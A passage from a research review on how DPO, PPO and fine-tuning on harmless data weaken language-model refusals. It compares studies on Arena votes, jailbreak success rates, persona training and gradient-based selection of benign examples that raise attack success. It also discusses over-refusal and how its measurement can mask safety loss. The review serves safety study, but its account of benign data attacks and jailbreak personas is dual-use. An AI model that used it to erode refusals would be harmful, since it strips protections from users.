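| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 90.5 | 46.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Synthetic | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Website visitors | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
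| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

Seven of the datasets left the safety score unchanged or raised it slightly, and five lowered it by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The two Arena sets lowered it by 24.5 and 33.7 points.

The amount of data can't explain the difference, because SHP-2 has more than 24 times as many pairs as the 2023 Arena set and lowered the safety score by only 1.4 points. Human judgement in general can't explain it either, since models trained on the other human-rated datasets all stayed above 90 on safety. The loss also wasn't necessary to make the model more helpful, because UltraFeedback improved instruction following at least as much as the Arena votes did without lowering the safety score.

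These datasets differ in how much safety content they contain. Anthropic's HH-RLHF includes comparisons for both harmlessness and helpfulness, so its good result doesn't show that benign pairs are safe to train on. PRM800k, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, is the clearest case of benign data in the table. Training on it changed the safety score by 0.1, but it is also the smallest dataset.

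### What the safety score can hide

The safety score is the average of two tests. ToxiGen gives the model prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier decides which of its continuations are toxic. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was a refusal. The XSTest result is an F1 score, which combines both kinds of mistake:

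$$
F_1 = \frac{2R_u}{2R_u + R_s + A_u}
$$

Here $R_u$ is the number of unsafe prompts refused, $R_s$ the number of safe prompts refused and $A_u$ the number of unsafe prompts answered. Refusing fewer safe prompts can therefore offset answering more unsafe ones. The next table shows this for four hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | ASR | F1 |
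|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 180 of 200 | 40 of 250 | 10% | 85.7 |
| Refuses less of everything | 156 of 200 | 8 of 250 | 22% | 85.7 |
| Refuses fewer unsafe prompts only | 156 of 200 | 40 of 250 | 22% | 78.8 |
| Refuses everything | 200 of 200 | 250 of 250 | 0% | 61.5 |

In the second row, the ASR more than doubles while F1 is unchanged. In the third row, F1 falls by 6.9 points, but averaging it with an unchanged ToxiGen result would halve the fall to about 3.5. The scores between 89.5 and 93.1 are therefore compatible with a real rise in harmful compliance, particularly because preference tuning for helpfulness could plausibly also reduce over-refusal.

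The Arena scores of 67.3 and 58.1 are too low for over-refusal alone to explain. TÜLU 2 started with an XSTest score of 85.3, which implies that about 98% of its ToxiGen continuations were not toxic. If DPO had made it refuse every XSTest prompt without changing its ToxiGen results, the average would still have been about 80. The model must therefore have answered more unsafe prompts, written more toxic text, or done both.

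The average doesn't show how much of the fall to 58.1 came from each benchmark. If it all came from XSTest, F1 would have dropped to about 18, the score of a model that refuses only 20 of the 200 unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones. If it all came from ToxiGen, about 69% of the continuations would have been toxic. Only the first of these failures would be a loss of refusals.

### Toxic taste or dislike of refusals

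Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read responses from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Ivison and colleagues removed ties and longer conversations, then used the winning response as the preferred one in each training pair. Safety fell after training on this data, which they interpreted as a sign that Arena voters generally prefer more toxic completions. But safety could also have fallen because voters disliked refusals, even if they had no preference for toxic text.

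There is good evidence for that dislike. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch analysed 49,938 one-turn comparisons, apparently from the same release as the 2024 set. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those due to a lack of live data. The classifier matched hand-made labels 88% of the time. For *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch also had two language models judge the same pairs.

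| Type of response | Wins with Arena voters | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 27% | 24% |

When an ethical refusal competed with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, voters preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. The AI judges also marked ethical refusals down, but far less severely. GPT-4o preferred them nearly four times as often as the voters did.

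The classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals, of which 51% lost and 8% won. If the two datasets match, the roughly 34,000 pairs from the 2024 Arena set that Ivison and colleagues used included about 1,350 with an ethical refusal as the rejected response and only about 210 with one as the chosen response. DPO on the 1,350 pairs makes refusals less likely directly, rather than as a side effect of training on unrelated prompts. The counts alone don't show whether 4% of the pairs could do so much damage, but *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* also used refusals as the rejected responses, and made refusals less likely.

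Some of the votes against refusals were reasonable because they penalized over-refusal. Pasch found that refusals did better on highly sensitive prompts, such as those involving illegal content. But the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) suggests that people don't distinguish very sharply between warranted refusals and over-refusals. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants thought a response was, compared with about 0.04% for the user's intent.

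Arena votes are also observational, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that Pasch's comparison makes no causal adjustment. Kireyev instead used chat logs to compare what users did after the same model refused or answered near-identical prompts. In 7 of 13 well-measured combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no detectable effect. A company that collects preferences from its own users therefore can't tell from Arena votes how heavily those users will penalize refusals.

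The two explanations make different predictions. If voters like toxic text, the chosen responses should be more toxic than the rejected ones even in pairs where neither response is a refusal. Anyone with the data could check this with a toxicity classifier. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made a similar measurement on HH-RLHF in *More RLHF, More Trust?* and found the opposite pattern, with a classifier flagging 5.7% of chosen responses as highly toxic and 8.6% of rejected ones.

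If dislike of refusals is the cause, removing every pair that contains an ethical refusal should prevent most of the damage, while removing the same number of pairs at random should not. Relabelling the original pairs with GPT-4o and repeating the DPO run would show how much of the damage depends on who judges the pairs. Each run would need separate results for toxic continuations, unsafe prompts and safe prompts. Both causes could also be at work, since a voter who asks for a cruel joke may dislike a refusal and enjoy the joke.

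Whichever explanation is right, the Arena result is weak evidence about benign data. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used the site's data to model when users choose to enter risky prompts, so such prompts are part of ordinary use. When a risky prompt is harmful and the voter chooses an answer over a refusal, the vote creates a safety pair with its labels reversed. Raw user feedback can contain such pairs even when nobody intended to collect them. *WildReward* (2026), a newer pipeline for learning from user feedback, checks for this by using a language model to examine each refusal and class it as justified if the user's request was harmful or sensitive.

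### UltraFeedback as a cleaner test

UltraFeedback is a more informative test of incidental drift. It consists of about 61,000 prompts from several sources, with responses from many models and ratings by GPT-4. The ratings contain some information about safety, but not much. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B reward model on UltraFeedback alone, it picked the safer response in 52.2% of a benchmark's safety comparisons, where guessing would get about 50%. A 13B model trained on a mixture that also included HH-RLHF and other datasets scored 85.9%. A 70B model trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 63.7%.

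If the preferences are close to neutral about refusals, any change in safety after DPO should come mostly from side effects. DPO on the full dataset barely changed the safety score. Other DPO runs used subsets with prompts from a single source.

| Source of UltraFeedback prompts | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 92.2 | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 91.6 | 45.4 |
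| Flan V2 | 20,939 | 91.3 | 48.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 90.6 | 48.7 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 87.5 | 50.3 |

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and posted online. Of the six subsets, its prompts produced the best instruction following and the lowest safety score, 4.3 points below the starting model. The scores have no error margins, but when the team cut StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar down to UltraFeedback's size and ran DPO again, their safety scores moved by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 4.3-point fall is therefore probably real, but a difference of half a point could be noise.

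The ShareGPT subset and the 2023 Arena set are almost the same size, and ordinary chatbot users wrote the prompts in both. Safety fell less than a fifth as much with the ShareGPT subset, where GPT-4 judged the responses, as with the Arena set, where voters did. This is consistent with the idea that the labels caused most of the decline, but the prompts and responses also differed. The ShareGPT result also shows that a dataset can look harmless as a whole and still contain a subset that weakens safety when a model is trained on that subset alone.

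The source of the responses mattered less. The team split UltraFeedback into three groups of 10,000 pairs by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Safety was 90.1 after tuning on responses from the strongest models, 91.5 for the middle group and 90.4 for the weakest.

Ivison and colleagues repeated their final recipe on a version of Llama 3 8B that they had tuned with the same SFT data. DPO lowered its safety score from 92.8 to 91.7 and raised its instruction-following score from 42.6 to 50.4. The small drop in safety is consistent with mild drift, but it's unclear from the combined score whether the model answered more harmful requests.

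### Reinforcement learning on the same votes

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for the older reinforcement learning approach, which trains the chat model against a reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained the reward model on the same preference pairs they used for DPO.

After tuning on the 2023 Arena data, TÜLU 2 scored 79.4 on safety with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. Its safety score fell about half as much with PPO, and its instruction-following score was only 1.1 points lower than with DPO. Across five datasets, PPO averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but the Arena data accounts for all of that advantage. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other, and DPO was slightly ahead on three.

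PPO may have lost less safety than DPO on Arena because of its penalty for leaving the reference model. If the model starts to answer a risky Arena prompt that it used to refuse, the penalty counts that change, while DPO can miss it. But the runs also used different settings: PPO made one pass over the prompts with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, and DPO made three passes with beta at 0.01. The smaller loss may partly reflect gentler training, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is safer in general. PPO also didn't correct the labels. A reward model trained on votes against refusals will pass that preference on, and the PPO-tuned model was still 12.4 points less safe than before.

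### Effects beyond refusals

*More RLHF, More Trust?* measured other kinds of behaviour after training on general preferences. Li and colleagues trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. The results don't measure safety drift in an aligned model, because all four were pretrained models with no safety training and the HH-RLHF data contained safety content. They are still useful because the team tested each model before training, after SFT on the chosen responses, and after either PPO or DPO.

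| Behaviour | Overall change | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall in PPO or DPO |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From below 40% to above 80% | SFT |
| Failure to recognize immoral acts | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, with further gains in PPO or DPO |
| Accuracy on truthfulness questions | Down 25% on average | SFT |
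| Disclosure of private information | Up 12% on average | PPO or DPO |

The content of the pairs explains the toxicity result. Some chosen responses were toxic, and the models learned to imitate them during SFT. The rejected responses were more toxic on average, so PPO and DPO, which use the comparison between responses, then partly corrected this.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model agrees with stereotypes more often because of sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user says. A simpler possibility is that it answers "yes" more often, which would make it look both more biased and more ethical on these tests. Every bias prompt asks if the model agrees with a stereotype, so "yes" is always the biased answer. The ethics prompts all describe an immoral act and ask if it is against human morality, so "yes" is always correct. If the tests also included statements that a fair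 model should accept and acts that are morally fine, they could separate a general tendency to answer "yes" from changed views about groups or morality.

Li and colleagues' truthfulness result is poor evidence that preference-tuning an aligned model makes it less truthful. They started from pretrained models, and most of the loss came from SFT. Ivison and colleagues started from a model that had already been through SFT, TÜLU 2, and found that DPO on the same dataset, HH-RLHF, raised its truthfulness score from 56.6 to 65.6. They also scored written answers for being both true and informative, whereas Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. The rise in privacy leaks is more relevant to a second round of tuning, since it came mainly from PPO and DPO. In that test, a user tells the model a secret, asks it to keep the secret, and then asks for it.

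### Newer models and current practice

Developers now often keep only the prompts from UltraFeedback and have the model they are training write new responses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as a pair. DPO on these pairs raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of helpfulness, from 28.2% to 46.8%.

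The study's main results cover only helpfulness and instruction following, so they don't show what happened to refusals. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that UltraFeedback leaves safety problems such as toxicity, bias and privacy unresolved. Their recipe could also weaken refusals in a way that using the original responses might not. An aligned model may refuse a harmful prompt in all five responses, in which case the best and worst are both refusals. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on data made up mostly of such pairs lowered refusal rates. How much this matters depends on how many harmful prompts remain in the set.

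Plaut's experiments with helpfulness DPO tested agents, so the closest recent measurement for chat comes from Latif and colleagues, who found that unsafe answers rose during the DPO stage of Olmo 3. Ivison and colleagues also saw small safety losses with several general datasets, although the Olmo mix differed by including safety pairs.

The results from newer models therefore give reason to expect modest drift from general preference data, but they don't show how much of it harmless pairs cause, or whether Arena-style votes would damage a current model as badly as they damaged TÜLU 2. The models that Sun and colleagues trained would be convenient to test first, since every method has the same four instruct models as its baseline. Running XSTest on each model before and after DPO, and reporting the unsafe and safe prompts separately, would show whether the gain in helpfulness came with more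 harmful answers or only with fewer needless refusals.

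## What domain and style tuning does to safety

Companies often tune a model for one subject or style. SFT on question-and-answer data in mathematics and medicine usually leaves refusals intact, while SFT on coding instructions often weakens them. There is less evidence on DPO, and it is mixed. Vennemeyer and colleagues reported that resistance to jailbreaks fell about as steeply under DPO as under SFT, whereas *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall change in safety after DPO. There are almost no direct tests of DPO on tone, persona or brand voice.

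### Six training objectives on four subjects

Vennemeyer and colleagues tuned aligned models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), engineering questions (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning and cybersecurity. They set out to vary only the training objective. All runs used LoRA and between 25,000 and 800,000 training tokens, or roughly 125 to 4,000 examples if each example is 200 tokens long.

In the table, $\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ measures how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one under the model, and $\lambda$ is the weight of an added term.

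| Objective | What training minimizes |
|---|---|
| SFT | $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ |
| DPO, as the paper states it | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ |
| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), as the paper states it | SFT loss $-\,\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| KL-regularized tuning | Task loss plus a penalty, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, for moving away from the reference model |
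| Conditional fine-tuning | SFT loss, with a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | SFT loss, with an explicit request for some undesirable behaviour added to half of the prompts |

Likelihood displacement can occur in DPO because, unlike ORPO, it has no SFT term that directly rewards keeping the chosen response likely. Inoculation prompting ties a bad behaviour to an explicit request, which is meant to keep the model from learning it as a general habit. The paper describes the KL term as a restraint but prints it with a minus sign, which would reward moving away from the reference model. The term's weight was only 0.001.

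The main safety measure was the ASR under five kinds of jailbreak, not on plain requests.

### Jailbreaks and accuracy as training grows

At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives had similar attack success rates (ASRs). The team reports that by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, ASR had risen for all of them, most steeply for SFT and DPO, and was lowest for ORPO. The paper's example is Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K and attacked with the "do anything now" persona.

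The team also ran the GSM8K comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. At 25,000 tokens, results depended mainly on the model. They began to group by objective only at 400,000 tokens.

A low ASR is less impressive if the model has also learned less. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama's results with two of the objectives were:

| Objective | ASR | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
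| ORPO | 8.7% | 60.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.3% | 73.5% |

ORPO's ASR was 0.6 percentage points lower, but its accuracy on the problems was 13.5 percentage points lower. ORPO was also less accurate at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens. Someone who needs a model good at mathematics would probably prefer inoculation prompting here, and would want to compare objectives at equal accuracy instead of equal training length.

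### Checking the headline against the averages

The paper also gives Llama's mean ASR over all five jailbreaks and all training lengths, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
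| KL-regularized | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

On engineering, law and cybersecurity, all six intervals overlap. The largest gap between any two objectives is 1.6 percentage points on engineering and 0.5 on law. There is no good reason to prefer one objective over another for those subjects based on these averages.

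GSM8K shows clearer differences, but they don't match the paper's headline claim. ORPO does have the lowest mean, but SFT and DPO come next, and KL-regularized tuning, which the paper recommends as a restraint, has the highest. If all six objectives started level and SFT then rose fastest, SFT should have a higher mean than KL-regularized tuning. Its mean is instead 3 percentage points lower, and the two intervals don't overlap. The steep rise for SFT may be specific to some jailbreaks, such as the "do anything now" persona.

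The averages also leave out the untuned model, so they can't show how much any objective raised the ASR. The study is reasonable evidence that longer training on a narrow subject can weaken resistance to some jailbreaks, but it does not establish a ranking of objectives.

### What kind of DPO the study tested

The DPO result is hard to generalize to a customer's harmless pairs because the rejected responses included unsafe ones, which gave DPO and ORPO safety information that plain SFT lacked. ORPO's low ASR on GSM8K may come partly from that information, not only from the form of its loss. Rerunning both objectives with rejected answers that are wrong but harmless would separate the two effects.

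The stated DPO loss also omits the reference model. Suppose a chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, so the aligned model gives it a log-probability 30 lower. Standard DPO subtracts this starting difference, so the loss begins at 0.693. Without the reference model, and with beta at 0.1, the scaled margin begins at −3 and the loss at 3.05. The gap in log-probabilities must then change by 50 instead of 20 to bring the loss down to 0.127. Some pairs would therefore push the model much further from its aligned starting point.

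The formula may be shorthand, since the paper cites the standard method. If the formula describes the actual training, the missing reference model could have made DPO look less safe than usual, while the unsafe rejected responses could have made it look safer. The net effect is unknown.

### Mathematics, medicine and code under SFT

Cao and colleagues compare subjects more clearly, though only for SFT. They tuned seven aligned chat models with LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples per run, ran each setup three times, and tested the models on plain harmful requests. Training on GSM8K or on MedQA, a set of medical questions, usually changed the rate of harmful compliance by no more than a few percentage points. Code-Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, raised it by at least 10 points in 15 of 21 runs, and the median rise was 15 points.

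The one exception was OLMo 2 13B, where tuning on GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in all three runs. The same dataset was safe for six other models. Repeated runs of the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a company that tests a single tuned model learns little about the next one it makes from the same data.

Taraghi and colleagues also found that overall safety fell significantly when they applied SFT on CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset, to four instruction-tuned models using several small-update methods. The drop was not significantly different from that in matched runs on general conversation. Coding data therefore doesn't seem especially dangerous, but it isn't safe just because it is technical.

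### LoRA and other small updates

Customers often tune a model without changing all of its weights. Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA, one way to do this, with three others. IA³ learns numbers that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns a string of artificial tokens to place before the input. P-tuning is a more flexible version of prompt tuning.

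The safety score was the percentage of 330 plain harmful instructions that received a response that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe. The following changes are averages over four models after five passes of supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's chosen responses.

| Method | Settings | Change in safety score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4, 8 and 16 | +4.9, +6.1, +7.1 |
| IA³ | Two choices of where to apply it | +1.0, +0.9 |
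| Prompt tuning | 20, 50 and 100 learned tokens | −6.3, −8.2, −13.2 |
| P-tuning | 20, 50 and 100 learned tokens | −15.3, +2.3, +2.6 |

The gains for LoRA need careful interpretation because one of the four models, Mistral 7B Instruct, had no documented safety training and began at 55.2%. LoRA and IA³ often made it safer, which raises their averages but doesn't show that they preserve existing refusals. Llama 3 8B, which began at 93.9%, was the most stable model. Gemma 7B, which began at 92.1%, was the only one whose safety fell significantly on average across all its runs.

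LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals, either. Tuning on coding instructions weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, which used a higher rank than Taraghi and colleagues' main runs and a learning rate ten times the lower one Taraghi and colleagues used.

The same study contains one of the few direct measurements of refusals before and after DPO on general preference pairs. Taraghi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for five passes on 20,785 pairs from UltraFeedback, which has little safety-related content. Overall safety did not change significantly. The changes varied less than under SFT, with a standard deviation of 3.45 points against 9.85, although the two methods' average results differed by less than 2 points. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues, who found a nearly unchanged safety score after DPO on UltraFeedback.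 The score used by Taraghi and colleagues covers only harmful requests, so a drop in needless refusals can't hide a loss of safety.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show that DPO is harmless. The team couldn't run DPO on Gemma, the model that lost the most safety elsewhere in the study, because of technical problems. They also discarded ten models that produced invalid outputs, six of them trained with DPO at the higher learning rate, and 19 that had become poor at conversation. Safety also changed significantly after DPO for requests involving child abuse and malware, which the overall score didn't show. Across all the runs in the study, responses became less safe for child abuse and safer for malware.

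### Models that people have tuned and published

Controlled experiments may not resemble what people do with open models. Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) tested fine-tunes that others had published on Hugging Face, a public repository. They used 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, and scored each answer by a vote of three language models.

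The next table covers the smaller models with an ordinary purpose, plus the one fine-tune whose documentation lists DPO. Score changes are relative to the aligned model from the same family, and negative numbers are worse. The weight change is how much the weights in one middle layer differ from the aligned model's.

| Model | Purpose and later training | Weight change | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
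|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained Llama 3.2 1B* | *None, for comparison* | *18.3%* | *−17.5* | *+3.5* |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, SFT then DPO | 18.3% | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| code-instruct | Code, a form of LoRA | 18.3% | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions, method not specified | 1.3% | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats, SFT | 3.8% | −2.0 | +10.3 |
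| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions, SFT with documented safety measures | 0.9% | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step, SFT | 2.4% | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen3 1.7B) | Competitive programming, SFT with LoRA | 1.9% | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools, reinforcement learning | 0.1% | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Aegis-SFT-DPO's safety score is not reliable evidence about safety drift from DPO on harmless pairs, although at face value it counts against DPO. The model's weights differ from the aligned model's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the pretrained model's do, so its creator probably began with the pretrained model, which had no refusals to lose. If so, training raised its safety score by about 3 points. Its training data also came from a content-safety collection, so it was not benign.

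Han and Takahashi report a mean safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that average counts the pretrained model as a fine-tune. Without that model and Aegis-SFT-DPO, the mean loss is a little over 1 point.

Sushi-Coder is a better candidate for real drift. Its weights stayed close to the aligned model's, yet it lost 13.5 points on safety and refused more harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looks much safer than its starting point, but it also refused far more harmless requests, so the two scores should be read together.

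These figures are all imprecise. In a check of the scoring, all three judges agreed on only 22% of answers, and the aligned Llama model started at 55.8 out of 100 on safety. Han and Takahashi deliberately chose well-documented models, so the results don't show how common safety losses are among published fine-tunes.

Their proposed repair is a small edit to the weights. They average the aligned model's internal states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and take the difference as a direction $v$ of length 1. Selected weight matrices $W$ in the tuned model then receive the change

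$$
\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).
$$

This edit multiplies the layer's existing output along $v$ by $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the setting for small models, the signal grows by 20%. The edit needs no training, and the same direction can be used for every fine-tune of a base model. In the Llama group, it raised mean safety from 50.9 to 59.3, above the aligned model's score, but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 2.1 points. A stronger edit to fine-tunes of Qwen3.5 27B raised safety by 5.6 points and lowered the score for harmless requests by 7.6.

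### Tone, persona and role-play

OpenAI recommends DPO for tone and style, but no published study seems to have applied DPO for brevity, warmth or brand voice and then measured refusals. The closest research is on personas.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt eleven personas, including humorous, poetic and nonchalant ones. A larger model wrote the chosen responses in character, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones in its usual style. Training used DPO with LoRA and a beta of 0.1, followed by SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the model described itself or talked to itself in character.

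One example suggests that a persona can change how a model refuses without removing the refusal. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replies only that it can't help. The casual version declines in a relaxed tone and recommends talking to a doctor, and the sarcastic one teases the user and mentions legal supplements. The team evaluated character, coherence and general ability but did not report a harmful-request benchmark, so the results don't show how often the persona versions still refuse.

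The recipe also carries a risk when the original model refuses a training prompt, because its plain refusal becomes the rejected response and DPO makes that refusal less likely. This does no harm when the chosen response is a refusal in character, as in the steroids example, but it could if the larger model stays in character and answers. Anyone building style pairs this way should check whether the chosen response also refuses whenever the rejected one does. Some of the personas aren't benign either. One, for example, deliberately gives harmful advice.

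An older study, *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested 32 models that another team had trained, through two phases of fine-tuning followed by DPO, to express the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The models had similar general ability but differed in toxicity, privacy and fairness, and the more extraverted, intuitive and feeling ones were easier to jailbreak. Because the study compares personalities with one another, it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO on a model that was already aligned.

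The largest measured loss comes from role-play fine-tuning, and it is not evidence about DPO. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports results for 95 models, each tuned to play one character. Their average safety score on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, fell from 98.46 to 74.78, while their role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32. The risk depended on the character. In one example, a model playing the hero of *Kung Fu Panda* uses his playful tone to justify harmful actions. The proposed remedy involves finding training examples that are harmful for a given role, so the data may not have been strictly benign. A brand voice that only makes sentences shorter or warmer is also a much smaller change than a new identity.

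Fine-tuning can shift a model's apparent character even when it isn't meant to. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether models agreed with statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. After training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, models agreed more with these statements if they were tuned with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting, but ORPO and KL-regularized tuning produced no detectable increase. Agreeing with such statements is a different failure from answering harmful requests, and the same models' results for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable.

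## Which properties of the training data drive the loss

A dataset's subject poorly predicts how training on it will affect refusals. Training on the same school mathematics problems left refusals intact in six models and sharply weakened them in a seventh. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of individual examples that predict the damage. In SFT, harmless examples tend to weaken refusals more when they push the weights in the same direction as harmful answers would. In preference data, the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses also matters, and when many rejected responses are refusals, the model can learn to refuse less in general. Almost all the direct measurements come from SFT, so applying them to preference pairs is partly inference.

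### Similarity to harmful examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by their resemblance to a few harmful questions with harmful answers. They took the examples from Alpaca and Dolly and used keywords to remove malicious prompts and refusals. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had answered none of the harmful test requests beforehand.

One of their measures compares the model's internal states at the end of each response. The other compares gradients. If $z$ is a harmless example, $z'$ a harmful one, $\ell$ the SFT loss and $\eta$ the step size, then one training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about

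$$
\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z), \nabla_\theta \ell(z')\rangle .
$$

A positive value means that training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. This is the overlap that the earlier toy model set by hand. He and colleagues scored each example by

$$
s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle ,
$$

where $g(z)$ is the example's gradient over the first ten tokens of the response, scaled to a standard length. The vector $g_{\text{harm}}$ averages the gradients of ten harmful prompts with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ does the same for those prompts with safe answers.

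The subtraction was essential. Without it, the 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples produced an ASR of 4.9% and the 100 lowest-scoring ones 47.9%, the reverse of what the score should predict. With it, the highest-scoring examples produced 53.3% and the lowest-scoring ones 17.5%. A random 100 produced only 8.2%, so on Dolly the score was better at finding damaging examples than safe ones.

On Alpaca it worked at both ends. The table gives the average ASR over five training runs with different random seeds.

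| 100 examples from Alpaca | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| The same kind of random sample, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Random mathematics and unit conversions | 56.3% |
| Most similar to harmful examples, by internal state | 71.0% |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5% |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced 65.8%. The harmless examples that were as damaging were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. All the top Alpaca examples selected by internal state had list or bullet-point answers. Selecting by gradient score gave a more varied set, in which 45 of the top 100 prompts asked for a list.

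The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that format itself contributes to the loss of safety, because it changed the layout of ordinary answers but not their subject. He et al. suggest that starting an answer with "1." shifts the model's first words away from an apology, which fits the shallow alignment account.

The mathematics result has held up less well. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised ASR to 41.0%, but the standard deviation across runs was 17.5 points, and Cao and colleagues later found that GSM8K usually changed harmful compliance very little. Ranking the problems by similarity of internal states gave the reverse of the expected order, with an ASR of 18.3% for the most similar and 47.3% for the least. The gradient score worked better. Its highest-scoring problems led to an ASR of 53.4% and a test accuracy of 21.0%, compared with 19.4% and 19.2% for its lowest-scoring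 problems. A developer could therefore have avoided much of the rise in ASR by training on the lowest-scoring problems, with little loss of accuracy.

The selected examples also weakened safety in models that weren't used to select them. Alpaca examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat raised ASR to 57.0% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.9% for 100 random examples, and to 49.3% in Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%.

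### Outliers and very short answers

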